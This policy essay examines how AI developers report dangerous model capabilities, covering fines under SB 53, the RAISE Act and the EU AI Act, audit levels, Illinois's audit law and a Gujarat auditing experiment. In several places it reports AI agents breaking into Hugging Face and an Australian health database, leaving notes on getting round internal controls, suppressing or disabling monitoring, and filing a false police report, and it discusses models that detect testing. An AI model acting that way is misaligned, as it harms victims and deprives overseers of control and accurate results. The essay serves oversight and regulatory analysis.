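As with the quiz on basic laboratory technique, failing an easy test is much better evidence of inability than failing a hard one. Suppose testers remove a model's safeguards, give it good tools and raise its token budget until its score stops rising. If it still can't complete the first few steps of a 32-step simulated attack, it is very unlikely to be able to complete all 32. The evidence would be much weaker if the model had stopped at step 25.

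In the earlier example, 9 of the 30 largest models are hazardous, and the ordinary test catches about 7 of them while wrongly flagging about 5 harmless ones. Suppose the easy test clears 10 of the 21 harmless models and none of the hazardous ones. If the regulator designates every model that the easy test doesn't clear, it will catch all 9 hazardous models but also burden 11 harmless ones. Compared with the ordinary test, this catches about 2 more hazardous models but burdens about 6 more harmless ones, which is worthwhile if missing a hazardous model is more than about three times as bad as burdening a harmless one.

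If models are designated as hazardous for passing an easy test, some harmless models will be designated along with the dangerous ones. Most people would accept that for biological weapons, at least if designation means extra security and restricted access rather than a ban. The problem gets worse as models improve, because more harmless models will pass the test.

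## Why developers may under-report risk, and why they may not

Better tests help a regulator only if developers run them and report the results. Reporting a dangerous ability usually costs a developer money. When OpenAI treated its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex as High for cybersecurity in February 2026, it sold the model to paying ChatGPT users straight away. But according to Fortune (2026), it held back full API access, which would have let customers run the model automatically and at scale. It also put the most sensitive security uses behind extra safeguards, including a programme for vetted professionals. If it had rated the model lower, it could presumably have sold all of this access on the first day.

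### When reporting pays

Let *C* be what a designation costs a developer in delays, restricted sales and compliance. If the developer conceals the result instead, somebody finds out with probability *p*. The developer then pays a fine *F* and suffers other losses *R*, such as lawsuits and departing customers. Concealment costs *p*(*F* + *R*) on average, so on money alone reporting pays when

*p*(*F* + *R*) > *C*.

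As a hypothetical example, suppose a designation would cost a developer $50 million, and concealing the risk has a 20% chance of being discovered. Reporting is then cheaper on average only if the fine and other losses from being caught exceed $250 million.

Maximum fines differ widely between existing laws. Under the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), a large developer can be fined up to $1 million per violation. Violations include a missing report, a misleading statement about risk, an unreported incident and a breach of the company's own framework. Only the state's attorney general can sue. Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1427* lists the limits under New York's RAISE Act as $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. The European Commission's *Article 101* sets the EU's limit at 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever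 is higher.

For a company with $20 billion in annual turnover, the formula gives these results:

| Law | Maximum fine | Average fine at a 20% chance of discovery | Other losses needed before reporting pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | $1 million per violation | $0.2 million | $249 million |
| RAISE Act, first violation | $1 million | $0.2 million | $249 million |
| RAISE Act, later violations | $3 million | $0.6 million | $247 million |
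| EU AI Act | $600 million | $120 million | None |

The American fines are too small to deter under-reporting here. Even if discovery were certain, a developer would rather pay $3 million than lose $50 million. One cover-up could involve several violations, but at $1 million each, it would take 250 for the expected fine under SB 53 to reach $50 million.

The EU's maximum fine is large enough on its own to deter concealment if the chance of discovery is above about 8%. But the Commission has to keep fines proportionate to the gravity and length of the offence. If it fined this company a tenth of the maximum, the expected fine would be $12 million and concealment would again be the cheaper option.

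Legislators cut both American fines. California's limit was originally $10 million, according to the California State Assembly's analysis of SB 53, and New York's limits were $10 million and $30 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. Concealing would still have been profitable in this example under the original limits. SB 1047 might have made it unprofitable, because that bill limited penalties to 10% of the cost of computing power for a first violation and 30% for later ones, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* explains. On a $1 billion training run, the average fine would be $20 million for a first violation and $60 million for later ones, so only a repeat offender would lose money by concealing.

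A court could also make the American fines unenforceable. SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company, is challenging a different California law, which requires developers to summarise their training data, arguing that forced disclosure violates its right to free speech. Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* reports that a broad ruling in the company's favour could threaten SB 53 and the RAISE Act. A lower court refused to suspend the training-data law, and the case went to appeal.

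The formula simplifies two things that have opposite effects on the incentive to conceal risk. A developer that gets caught will probably face the designation as well, so concealment may only postpone *C*. If getting caught always led to designation and the full loss of *C*, the fine and other losses would need to exceed $200 million in this example instead of $250 million. But a developer earns most of a model's revenue in the months before a better model replaces it, so a developer whose secret comes out after a year may already have made the sales that an honest report would have prevented.

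The chance that a developer's false report is discovered also depends on the type of danger. If a model can break into companies' computer systems, a victim may eventually notice. But if a model can help a novice make a virus and nobody tries, the false report might never be discovered.

### Hiding a score, skipping a test and raising the bar

Suppose three developers, Ash, Birch and Cedar, have identical models. On a hacking test, each model scores 70 with a large token budget and 45 with a small one.

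Ash has a threshold of 60. It runs the full test, gets 70 and reports 45. Birch has the same threshold but pays only for the small budget, so it gets and reports 45. Cedar runs the full test and reports 70, but its framework sets the threshold at 90. None of the three designates its model as hazardous, but only Ash lied about its result.

Ash's lie is risky, because the test logs exist and several employees have probably seen them. Birch has no such secret, although a regulator who asked for the token budget would see that the test was weak. Cedar has published everything, so outsiders can complain that 90 is too high, but they can't accuse it of concealment.

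SB 53 treats the three differently. Ash has made a false statement about risk. Birch probably complies unless its framework promised a fuller test, since the law requires a summary of the assessments a developer did under its own framework. Cedar also complies, because the law lets developers define their own thresholds. If Cedar had raised its threshold from 60 to 90 last week, it would have to publish the new framework with a justification within 30 days, but it wouldn't need anyone's approval.

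So a developer that wanted to avoid designation would be foolish to copy Ash. A shortage of proven lies is weak evidence that developers are candid, because the safer ways to avoid designation don't require lying.

Birch and Cedar could also be innocent. Birch may have run out of time before a launch, and Cedar's experts may sincerely believe that a score of 70 is harmless. An outsider can't tell from the reports, particularly when the threshold isn't a number. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* also found that several companies judged their risk relative to competitors, and warns that this could let the whole industry lower its standards.

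### The advantage of not knowing

Ball and Ramakrishnan object that capability triggers give a company a reason not to look for dangerous abilities. Suppose a thorough test costs $1 million and has a 30% chance of finding an ability that would lead to the $50 million designation. Running the test costs an honest developer $16 million on average, which is the $1 million fee plus 30% of $50 million. Skipping it costs nothing if the law applies only to risks that the developer knows about.

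Raising the fine for concealment can make this worse. Under SB 53's fine, a dishonest developer risks little by running the test, because it can hide a bad result at little extra expense. An enormous fine would force it to report the bad result, so its best option would be to avoid getting one. The higher fine would stop Ash from lying, but Ash might then behave like Birch.

Developers have good reasons to test anyway, because they need to know what their product can do and an undetected danger can lead to an expensive accident. A large company is therefore unlikely to skip testing altogether, and more likely to stop at a small token budget when the score is comfortably low.

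The same problem affects incident reporting. SB 53 gives a developer 15 days to report a critical safety incident after discovering it, so a company with poor monitoring has less to report. Johnson (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* that METR has told Congress many frontier companies rely mainly on other AI systems to monitor models during tests, or on instructions in the prompt to restrain them.

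The Hugging Face breach shows how much a developer can miss. The Iowa Attorney General (2026) and 14 colleagues wrote to OpenAI in August that the company had traced the attack to its own models only after Hugging Face detected the intrusion and reported it to the FBI. Citing press reports, they said there had been warnings, including notes in which an agent explained how to get around OpenAI's internal controls. They also said staff had struggled to keep up with the data from several tests running at once. That looks more like overload than a deliberate choice not to know, but the time allowed for reporting would start late either way.

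The attorneys general also told OpenAI to stop running internal tests that prompt its models to attempt advanced hacking, until it could show that it ran them safely. The demand was understandable given what had just happened, but those tests show whether a model has reached a dangerous level of hacking ability. If OpenAI had stopped them and kept developing the models, it would have known less about how well the models could hack.

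A law can give developers less reason to avoid learning about risks by holding them responsible for what they should have known. The EU can fine a provider for negligent as well as intentional violations, and for refusing to let the Commission evaluate its model. SB 53 partly follows this approach, because it excuses a false statement made in good faith only if the statement was also reasonable under the circumstances. A court might decide that it wasn't reasonable to call a model safe after one minimal test.

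Regulators could also designate any large model that the developer hasn't tested properly. In the example, skipping the test would then cost the full $50 million while running it would cost $16 million on average, so even a selfish developer would test. The developer would still have a reason to test badly, because a low score would save it $50 million. Regulators would therefore have to specify how thorough the test must be.

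### Delays, omissions and motives

There is plenty of evidence that developers have published safety information late or not at all, but much less about why. Google made an experimental version of Gemini 2.5 Pro available in March 2025 but didn't publish its model card, a summary of the model's abilities and safety tests, until April. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 that April without an equivalent document, saying it wasn't a frontier model. When California's legislators passed SB 53 later that year, they included a finding that not all developers' reporting was consistent and sufficient.

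These cases prove lateness and omission, but not that either company was hiding a bad result, since a company in a hurry will publish good results late too. SB 53 now requires a report on or before the day of release, which makes the motive less important.

In February 2026, Anthropic publicly dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause if it didn't have a significant lead over competitors. Critics can fairly say that a promise means little if a company can withdraw it when it becomes hard to keep. But dropping the pledge didn't conceal anything, and it may have made honest reporting easier. A company that has promised to stop work when its model crosses a threshold has a strong reason to find that the model hasn't crossed it. Without the promise, the company has less to lose by designating its model hazardous,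 though the designation also protects the public less.

The first prominent accusation under SB 53 concerned GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI's framework required special safeguards against deception and sabotage for models with High cyber ability. *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reported that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of releasing the model without them. OpenAI replied that the safeguards were necessary only if a model could also work independently for long periods, and that this model had not shown that ability. It admitted that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and said it had clarified the meaning in the report released with the model.

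Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode, who had criticised the veto of SB 1047, didn't find the wording ambiguous. The Midas Project added that OpenAI's previous, weaker model had already topped benchmarks for working independently. California's attorney general would neither confirm nor deny an investigation.

OpenAI disclosed the disputed decision publicly on the day of release, but it handled uncertainty inconsistently. It said it had no "definitive evidence" that the model reached High in cybersecurity, but applied the label because it couldn't rule the possibility out. It also had no definitive test of long-range autonomy, but it relied on rough substitute tests and its experts' judgment to conclude that the extra safeguards weren't needed. If OpenAI had applied the cautious standard to both abilities, the safeguards would probably have been required. This doesn't prove bad faith,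 but it shows how a company can be cautious about one threshold and lenient about another.

The delay was clearer in the Australian case. OpenAI learned in August 2026 that one of its agents had got into an Australian government health database, and notified Australia in September. The agency responsible for the data had reason to want to know sooner. It is unclear from the delay alone whether OpenAI was still investigating or was putting off bad news, but the Hugging Face breach in July had given it good reason to treat such discoveries as urgent.

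SB 53 probably wouldn't have required a report of the Australian intrusion. Most of its categories of critical incident require a death, an injury or a catastrophe, so a model can break into a government database without triggering the state's main reporting rule. The one category that requires no such harm covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. The Assembly's analysis notes that amendments had narrowed some categories to incidents that actually cause harm.

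California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on November 16. In the California Attorney General's *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026), he accused the company of misleading and endangering the public. Johnson reports that Bonta says in his complaint that OpenAI withheld "the full universe of incidents known to the company" and answered his subpoenas with blog posts, a little public information and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* quotes him as calling the Hugging Face attack one of 80 known incidents.

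OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, said the company had published detailed technical and independent reports and had engaged constructively with Bonta's office. He also said the suit seemed to single OpenAI out for a problem that every major laboratory had identified. The second claim has some support. Four nonprofits had sued five developers a few days earlier, and the Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) includes incidents involving Anthropic's models, such as a false report to the Philadelphia police. But the charge that OpenAI withheld information about its own problem could be true even though other companies have the same one.

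No court had ruled on Bonta's claims by early December. If he is right about the subpoenas, that would be much stronger evidence of concealment than a late model card, because OpenAI would have held back information after an official with legal authority asked for it. But companies often fight over how much a subpoena requires, and their lawyers redact documents for many reasons.

### Reasons to report anyway

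If OpenAI cared only about money from the next few months, it would have had little reason to classify GPT-5.3-Codex as High on uncertain evidence, or GPT-6 Astra as Critical. The formula can explain these decisions if *R* is large, and there are good reasons to think it is.

In the example, other losses of $249 million, about 1.2% of the invented company's annual revenue, were enough to make reporting worthwhile under SB 53. Banks and hospitals that gave an AI agent access to their systems might well leave if they learned that its developer had lied about a dangerous ability. A frontier developer also releases several models a year and needs people to believe each new report, so one exposed lie can damage sales of every later product.

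Lawsuits may cost more than the fines in AI laws. Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026) reports that Bonta sued OpenAI for public nuisance and under California's Unfair Competition Law, and asks for $2,500 per violation. At that rate, the total would be $200,000 if a court counted each of the 80 incidents as one violation, or $250 million if it counted 100,000 misled users. The Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that Bonta also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the practices he objects to.

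Liability encourages honesty less than these figures suggest, because people can also sue over dangers that a company discloses. In October, OpenAI reported that agents it used internally could suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. About a month later, it published research finding that models become harder to supervise as they get more capable. The Associated Press notes that Bonta cited both in his case against the company. He could hardly ignore them, but developers' lawyers will have noticed that candid reports can be used in a complaint.

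Employees make a concealed result harder to keep secret. Suppose 20 people know about it and each independently has a 2% chance of revealing it during the year. The chance that at least one does is 33%. That alone would reduce the losses needed to make reporting worthwhile from $250 million to about $150 million. SB 53 protects some of these people from retaliation, but *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports that late amendments narrowed who qualifies.

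Leaks by staff are much less of a threat to a company that never ran the test. An engineer at Ash can reveal that the real score was 70, while one at Birch can say only that a bigger token budget might have produced a higher score, which is less likely to make the news.

People who run AI companies may also simply not want to cause a disaster. The formula leaves out this motive, which probably affects some decisions. But a regulator can't measure how much a company's leaders care about avoiding harm, and those leaders may change.

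### Do developers exaggerate the danger?

Some critics instead accuse developers of overstating the danger of their models. Calling a model too dangerous to release also implies that it is extremely powerful, which appeals to investors and customers. Frightening claims may also lead to rules that big companies can afford and small ones can't. A $10 million compliance bill would be 0.05% of revenue for a company that earns $20 billion, but 5% for one that earns $200 million.

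Claude Mythos is the best-known example. In April 2026 Anthropic said that the model's hacking ability made it too dangerous for general release. Dean Ball, who had helped write the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, describes the reaction in *No to laissez-faire on AI, yes to a light touch*. Some people doubted the claim, but JPMorgan Chase, Apple and Microsoft joined Anthropic's project to fix the flaws Mythos had found, and the Treasury secretary and the chair of the Federal Reserve called an urgent meeting of bank leaders.

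These reactions show that well-informed people took the claim seriously, although some may have been relying on Anthropic's own account. Mythos's success in the AI Security Institute's 32-step simulated attack is better evidence that the ability was real. It doesn't settle whether the ability justified withholding the model from the public, which is harder to check when sceptics can't test the model themselves.

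Withholding a product also costs money, so it is more convincing than a warning about a model already on sale. It isn't conclusive, since Anthropic could still win business from companies that got early access.

The theory about burdening rivals doesn't fit SB 53 very well. The law's heavier duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, so smaller competitors are exempt from them. SpaceXAI's lawsuit also shows that at least one large developer would rather fight disclosure rules than use them against rivals. The theory is more plausible for laws that require every developer to run expensive tests.

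A company can exaggerate one danger and play down another. Hacking ability is useful to paying customers, so calling a model dangerously good at it also advertises the model. Customers seem unlikely to pay extra for a model that is dangerously good at deceiving its developer. If publicity drives designations, they should mostly concern abilities that companies can sell. OpenAI's caution about cyber ability and leniency about autonomy fit that pattern, but its High rating for ChatGPT agent and Anthropic's CB-1 findings don't, because both concern biological or chemical weapons. There are too few designations to tell how much publicity matters.

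### When designation hurts more

The consequences of designation affect developers' incentives both to exaggerate a model's risk and to conceal it. If the label costs a developer only $5 million in paperwork but brings in $20 million from security customers, the developer gains by claiming it for a model that doesn't qualify. If the label leads to a ban, hardly anyone will exaggerate, but developers will have a much stronger incentive to conceal risk.

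Suppose designation cost $1 billion because it kept a model off the market for months. With a 20% chance of discovery, the fine and other losses would have to exceed $5 billion before reporting cost less than staying silent. The EU's maximum fine for the invented company, $600 million, is less than an eighth of that. The average cost of running an honest test would rise from $16 million to $301 million, giving developers far more reason to test weakly as well. Officials took Fable 5 offline for nineteen days, so developers can't be sure that bad news will lead only to a request.

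A developer has less to gain from hiding a score if it expects to keep most of its sales. OpenAI could classify GPT-5.3-Codex as High without losing much business, partly because it could still sell the model to ordinary users. This is another reason to designate models by hazard but base the expensive duties on risk, so that the label costs developers little.

Regulators can also treat a developer that reports promptly better than one that gets caught. If prompt reporting cut the cost of designation from $50 million to $20 million, the losses needed to make honest reporting the less expensive choice would fall from $250 million to $100 million. SB 53 already exempts incident reports from public-records requests, which spares developers some embarrassment. A state could go further and waive fines for problems that developers disclose quickly.

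Such discounts have a limit, because the designation is meant to impose some of the cost. If a model can guide a novice through making a nerve agent, the developer has to restrict access to it, however honest the report was. For dangers like that, *C* will stay high, so the regulator has to increase the fine or the chance of discovery. If designation costs the developer $1 billion, raising the chance of discovery from 20% to 40% would halve the losses needed to deter hiding, from $5 billion to $2.5 billion. A higher fine would deter only developers who hide results, whereas an inspector who can rerun the test could also catch those who didn't test properly.

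## Whether outside checks make reports more truthful

Having an inspector rerun a developer's tests makes reports more truthful only if the inspector is honest. In many industries, companies choose and pay their own inspectors, which gives the inspectors a reason to be lenient. The best evidence on how much this matters and how to fix it comes from factories in western India.

### Pollution audits in Gujarat

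Since 1996 the state of Gujarat has required factories with a high potential to pollute to submit an environmental audit every year. Each factory hires and pays an auditor, who visits three times a year to measure the pollution in its air and waste water. An auditor can't work for the same factory for more than three years in a row, and can lose its certification for a false report. But factories shopped around, and some auditors charged as little as $200, less than the cost of taking the measurements.

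Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different system with the state's pollution regulator. They took 473 factories around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat and randomly chose about half of them for four changes, which lasted two years:

- The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random, and the factory had to use that auditor.
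- A central fund paid the auditors a flat fee of 45,000 rupees (about $900), enough to cover the measurements and leave a modest profit.
- Engineers from independent colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the engineers'. The least accurate quarter of auditors got 35,000 rupees per audit and the most accurate half got 52,500.

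Under the old system, many of the auditors' reports were false. For airborne particles, auditors reported that 93% of factories were within the legal limit, but engineers who repeated the measurements found that 59% were over it. Almost three quarters of the auditors' readings were just below the limit, compared with only 19% of the engineers'. Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported about 29% of readings as legal.

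The four changes cut these false reports by about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time, and the same firm reported more violations under the new one, so better auditors don't explain the improvement. Some false reporting continued. Auditors under the new system reported 39% of particle readings as just below the limit, compared with 14% in the repeat measurements.

The factories' average pollution also fell by 0.21 standard deviations, although part of that difference comes from a few extremely dirty factories in the comparison group. When the researchers capped the most extreme readings, the fall was between 0.11 and 0.14. Most of the reduction came from the worst polluters, and the share of readings within the limit barely changed. This is probably because the regulator saved its harshest penalties for the worst polluters, so they had the most to fear from honest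 reports. The regulator threatened closure or cut off the power in more than 70% of cases where a factory exceeded the limit tenfold, but in less than 10% of cases where the excess was under 50%.

Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes as a package, so they can't tell how much each one contributed. They argue that the changes depend on one another. For example, if factories could still choose their auditors, auditors would still benefit from a reputation for leniency, even with repeat checks. Reported pollution jumped when the bonus for accuracy began, which suggests that the bonus helped, but the researchers hadn't randomised it.

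AI models should be easier to check than factories in one respect. A factory's emissions vary from day to day, but a developer can keep an exact copy of a model, so an inspector can run the same test at the same settings and expect a similar score. A repeat test would expose Ash, the invented developer in the last section that got 70 and reported 45. But Gujarat's results may not fully carry over to AI. Its factories didn't set their own pollution limits, as Cedar did, and engineers broadly agree on how to measure dust. The state also had about 40 audit firms to choose from and a regulator that used its powers. In the year before the experiment, the regulator had cut off the utilities of about 10% of the factories.

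### Cars, aircraft and chemicals

Carmakers run most American emissions tests on their own cars, and the government repeats some of the tests. In 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency announced that Volkswagen's diesel cars contained software that detected the laboratory test and turned the pollution controls fully on only during it. On the road, the cars emitted up to 40 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides. Repeating the laboratory test would have produced the same false result. Researchers at West Virginia University found the discrepancy by driving the cars with portable equipment that measured their emissions.

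Volkswagen's software is comparable to an AI model that recognises when someone is testing it. Volkswagen's engineers deliberately wrote software that behaved differently in tests, but a model could learn to do this without anybody intending it, so an honest developer could pass on a misleading result. Outside checks are also harder with an unreleased model, because outsiders can't get hold of one as easily as the researchers in West Virginia could get hold of a Volkswagen.

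The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) delegates much of the work of certifying Boeing aircraft, including the 737 MAX, to Boeing employees. Two 737 MAX planes crashed, in 2018 and 2019, and killed 346 people, after flight-control software pushed the nose down in response to a faulty sensor. Boeing had made that software more powerful during development. In 2021 the company admitted that two of its pilots had deceived the FAA officials who decided what training airline crews needed.

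The case shows that a regulator that relies on a company's experts may not know enough to notice what they have left out. The FAA was in a much stronger position than any AI regulator, with detailed technical standards and the power to ground the plane. Delegation had worked for decades in an industry with very few fatal crashes, though, so the case doesn't prove that it always fails.

EU chemicals law is the closest match to designating AI models by named capability. Under a 2008 regulation, the companies that sell a substance use published criteria to decide whether it belongs in hazard classes such as "explosive" or "carcinogenic". Authorities normally set the classification for the most serious health hazards, including cancer. Companies send their classifications to a public inventory, and different companies often classify the same substance differently.

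Those disagreements show a regulator where to look. AI has no equivalent, because a closed model has only one developer and so only one classification. The chemicals classification regulation also mostly lets companies rely on existing health data, so a company could avoid a bad label by not studying its product. A separate law, REACH, addresses this by requiring companies to supply more safety data as they sell larger quantities. A compute threshold that determines which models need testing works in roughly the same way.

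### Four levels of AI audit

Outside testers already examine some AI models, but "audit" can mean anything from two weeks of testing a chatbot to years of work inside the company. *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to distinguish these. Its cost estimates are very rough.

| Level | Time | What the auditor can see | What the auditor could still miss | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
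| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Several versions of a model through its programming interface, with safety filters on or off, and a few internal documents | Abilities that need skilled elicitation, and any deliberate concealment | $300,000 to $600,000 |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months | Some of the model's internals, samples of training and testing logs, records of computing use, and staff in several departments | Problems in whatever the auditor didn't sample, and secret training runs | $1 million or more |
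| AAL-3, high | Several years | All models and their weights, with continuous monitoring and authority to examine any decision | Very sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | All of this, plus tamper-evident records, hardware inspections and surprise visits by several independent teams | Methods of evasion that nobody has thought of | Several million dollars a year |

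The paper recommends AAL-1 for frontier AI in general and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. According to the paper, AAL-3 was very difficult and AAL-4 infeasible in January 2026, but both might be ready during 2027 if investment started soon.

At the lower two levels, an auditor assumes that the company isn't trying to deceive anyone. At AAL-1, the auditor accepts most of what Ash says. At AAL-2, the auditor reruns a sample of the company's own tests, and would discover Ash's false score if the sample included the hacking test. The auditor might also notice from the logs that Birch had stopped at a small token budget. As the paper acknowledges, even AAL-3 shouldn't satisfy someone who thinks a company would cheat at any opportunity.

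An accurate audit of one model can also give a misleading picture of the company, because a developer has many models at once, including unreleased ones and versions with looser safeguards for particular customers. The model that broke into Hugging Face in July was unreleased, so an audit of OpenAI's public products would have missed it. Findings also go out of date when the company loosens a filter or gives the model a new tool. For these reasons, the paper recommends that auditors examine the whole company, including its computing hardware and how it makes decisions, and that findings lapse automatically when their assumptions stop being true.

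Developers reasonably worry that an auditor who can see a model's weights could leak them. Auditors worry that a company that sees their questions can train its model on the answers. One solution is a secure computing environment that hides each side's secrets from the other. The nonprofit OpenMined has tested such a system with Anthropic and Britain's AISI, but only on small models that weren't in commercial use.

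### What Illinois will require

In July 2026 Illinois became the first state to require independent audits of frontier developers, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). The law takes effect on January 1, 2027, and the audits start a year later. It otherwise closely follows California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026).

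The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) requires a developer to hire an outside auditor every year if it has trained a model using more than 10²⁶ operations and has annual revenue above $500 million. The auditor must have access to people with technical expertise in frontier AI safety, and neither side may have a financial interest in the other. The developer can pay the auditor, but can't make the payment depend on the result.

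The auditor gets all reasonably necessary materials without redactions, but the developer can require the auditor to read them on the developer's premises and take no copies. In the report, the auditor must state whether the developer substantially complied with the law, describe any material deviations, assess the developer's internal controls and explain how it reached its conclusions. The lead auditor must sign the report.

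This audit could fall anywhere from AAL-1 to AAL-2, depending on what the auditor considers reasonably necessary. The auditor checks compliance, and the law doesn't require the auditor to judge whether a model is hazardous. As under SB 53, Ash would be in breach, Birch would probably pass, and Cedar would pass easily.

Illinois's arrangement also resembles Gujarat's old one. The company picks and pays the auditor, so an auditor who wants the job again next year has a reason to be lenient. Illinois is even laxer in one respect, because it doesn't limit how many years a developer can keep the same auditor. It also doesn't provide for anyone to repeat the auditor's work. But a well-known audit firm has more to lose from a scandal than a $200 pollution auditor did, so it may behave better.

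The public will see a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days of the developer receiving it, and the state also gets a redacted copy. Developers can remove trade secrets and anything that would endanger cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but they have to describe the kind of material they removed and explain why. Some redactions will be necessary, since nobody should publish details of how a model helps make a nerve agent. But it is odd that a private auditor can read material that the developer can hide from the attorney general.

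The penalties are also small. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) gives the maximum penalty as $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. A thorough audit might cost $1 million, so a developer that cared only about money would lose nothing by skipping the first audit and paying the fine. Most large companies would want to avoid the lawsuit, but the fine adds very little to that deterrent.

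### Registered auditors, pledges and embedded evaluators

Illinois requires audits without saying which firms are fit to do them. California has started with rules for the auditors. In September 2026 Governor Newsom signed two laws that CIO Dive describes as a framework for independent evaluation. SB 813 sets out how outside organisations can assess whether AI systems comply with state law, and AB 1405 creates a state register of AI auditors, with standards for their independence and integrity. SB 813's author, state senator Jerry McNerney, called it a landmark law that put California ahead of Washington, according to his office's *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*.

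CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) records the bill as enacted on September 9. GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) notes that California laws normally take effect the following January, so by December nobody could judge how well the scheme worked. The two states' laws would fit together well. Neither a register of auditors nor a duty to hire an auditor helps much alone, because companies could ignore the register or hire any consultancy.

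At the federal level, outside checks rest mostly on companies' promises. In late September 2026, six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, signed a voluntary White House accord that covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. The accord has no legal force, so the government couldn't fine a company that hired a lenient auditor or none. The Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, a bill in Congress, would go further. De Mooy describes it as combining transparency rules, independent audits and security testing for frontier systems, with a compute threshold of 10²⁶ operations.

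Federal rules could also change what Illinois can do. A developer can satisfy the Illinois act by following a federal law or guidance document, but only if the state has approved it and it requires audits at least as strict in substance as the act's. A voluntary accord doesn't seem to qualify.

In his September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to accepting embedded evaluators, who are outsiders working inside the company. Sam Altman then pledged that OpenAI would do the same.

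An embedded evaluator could catch things an annual auditor wouldn't. If Birch's engineers stopped a test at a small token budget, the evaluator could ask why the same day, instead of finding it in a log ten months later. An evaluator present during training could also see dangerous abilities appear before release. This would be close to AAL-3 if the evaluator could look at anything and publish what they found.

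But Duflo and colleagues cite psychological research suggesting that auditors who become deeply involved in their clients' interests cannot stay impartial. In their own study, however, auditors in Gujarat became much more honest when their incentives changed. An evaluator working inside Anthropic would need a salary from somebody else, a fixed term, and a right to publish that the company can't veto. Without that right, the company could stop the evaluator from publishing a problem, much as it could stop an employee.

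### Britain's access to American models

AISI doesn't depend on developers for its income, so it avoids the main problem in Gujarat. Much of the best public evidence on models' hacking ability comes from its tests. But it can test models before release only because companies voluntarily let it, and almost all of those companies are American.

In September 2026 news reports said that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from British testers until the US government had reviewed them. The same month, AISI published a letter saying that, according to Anthropic, no organisation outside the United States had access to Mythos 5.1. In October Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said that AISI was now testing the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon, according to The Indian Express, though he didn't list them all. He said he was very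 confident that AISI could test the newest models, and added that a country relying on someone else's technology has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome". Ministers had never confirmed that AISI had lost access more widely.

AISI could presumably have tested Fable 5.1, the public version of the same model, but its extra safeguards would have affected the results.

In Gujarat, a factory had to use the auditor it was assigned. Britain could pass a law giving AISI a similar right to inspect models sold in the country. That would help with released models, because a developer that refused inspection would lose British customers. It would help much less before release, when the developer has nothing to sell in Britain yet and the US government may be telling it to wait.

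### Employees who report problems

An auditor sees what the company shows, while employees see what happened. Whistleblower laws try to make it safe for them to say so.

The Illinois act defines a "covered employee" as someone responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An earlier text of the bill from the Illinois General Assembly barred developers from punishing a covered employee for telling the state, a federal authority or a manager about a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or about a violation of the act. That text also required large developers to set up an anonymous internal channel, tell the employee every month what they were doing about the report, and share reports with their directors every quarter. Directors and officers would not see accusations against themselves. Davis Wright Tremaine lists stronger internal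 reporting as one way the enacted law goes beyond the California and New York laws it was modeled on.

This protects some people much better than others. A safety tester at Ash who revealed the real score of 70 would be reporting a violation. A tester at Birch who thought the test was too weak would find it harder to qualify for protection, because running a weak test may not break the law. That tester would need reasonable cause to believe that the model posed a specific danger, and Birch ran the weak test to avoid finding out whether it did. A salesperson who overheard the conversation wouldn't be a covered employee, although the state's general whistleblower law might still protect them.

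Even so, better protection could make a large difference to outright lying. In the earlier example, where 20 people know about a hidden result, raising each person's chance of revealing it from 2% to 5% would raise the overall chance from 33% to 64%. Legal protection also costs the state almost nothing. *Frontier AI Auditing* suggests that AAL-4 also include bounties for people who reveal hidden computing power, which would encourage more reports but probably more false ones too.

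### Who should pay and choose

If Illinois copied Gujarat, the state would keep a list of approved auditors, assign one to each developer at random, pay the auditors from a common fund and have a second team repeat a fifth of their tests.

Paying for this wouldn't be difficult. If ten developers each needed a $1 million audit, the fund would need $10 million a year plus the cost of the repeat checks. For a company with revenue just above $500 million, the smallest that has to hire an auditor, $1 million is about 0.2% of revenue. Illinois already requires large developers to pay the state a fee, so it could collect the money the same way.

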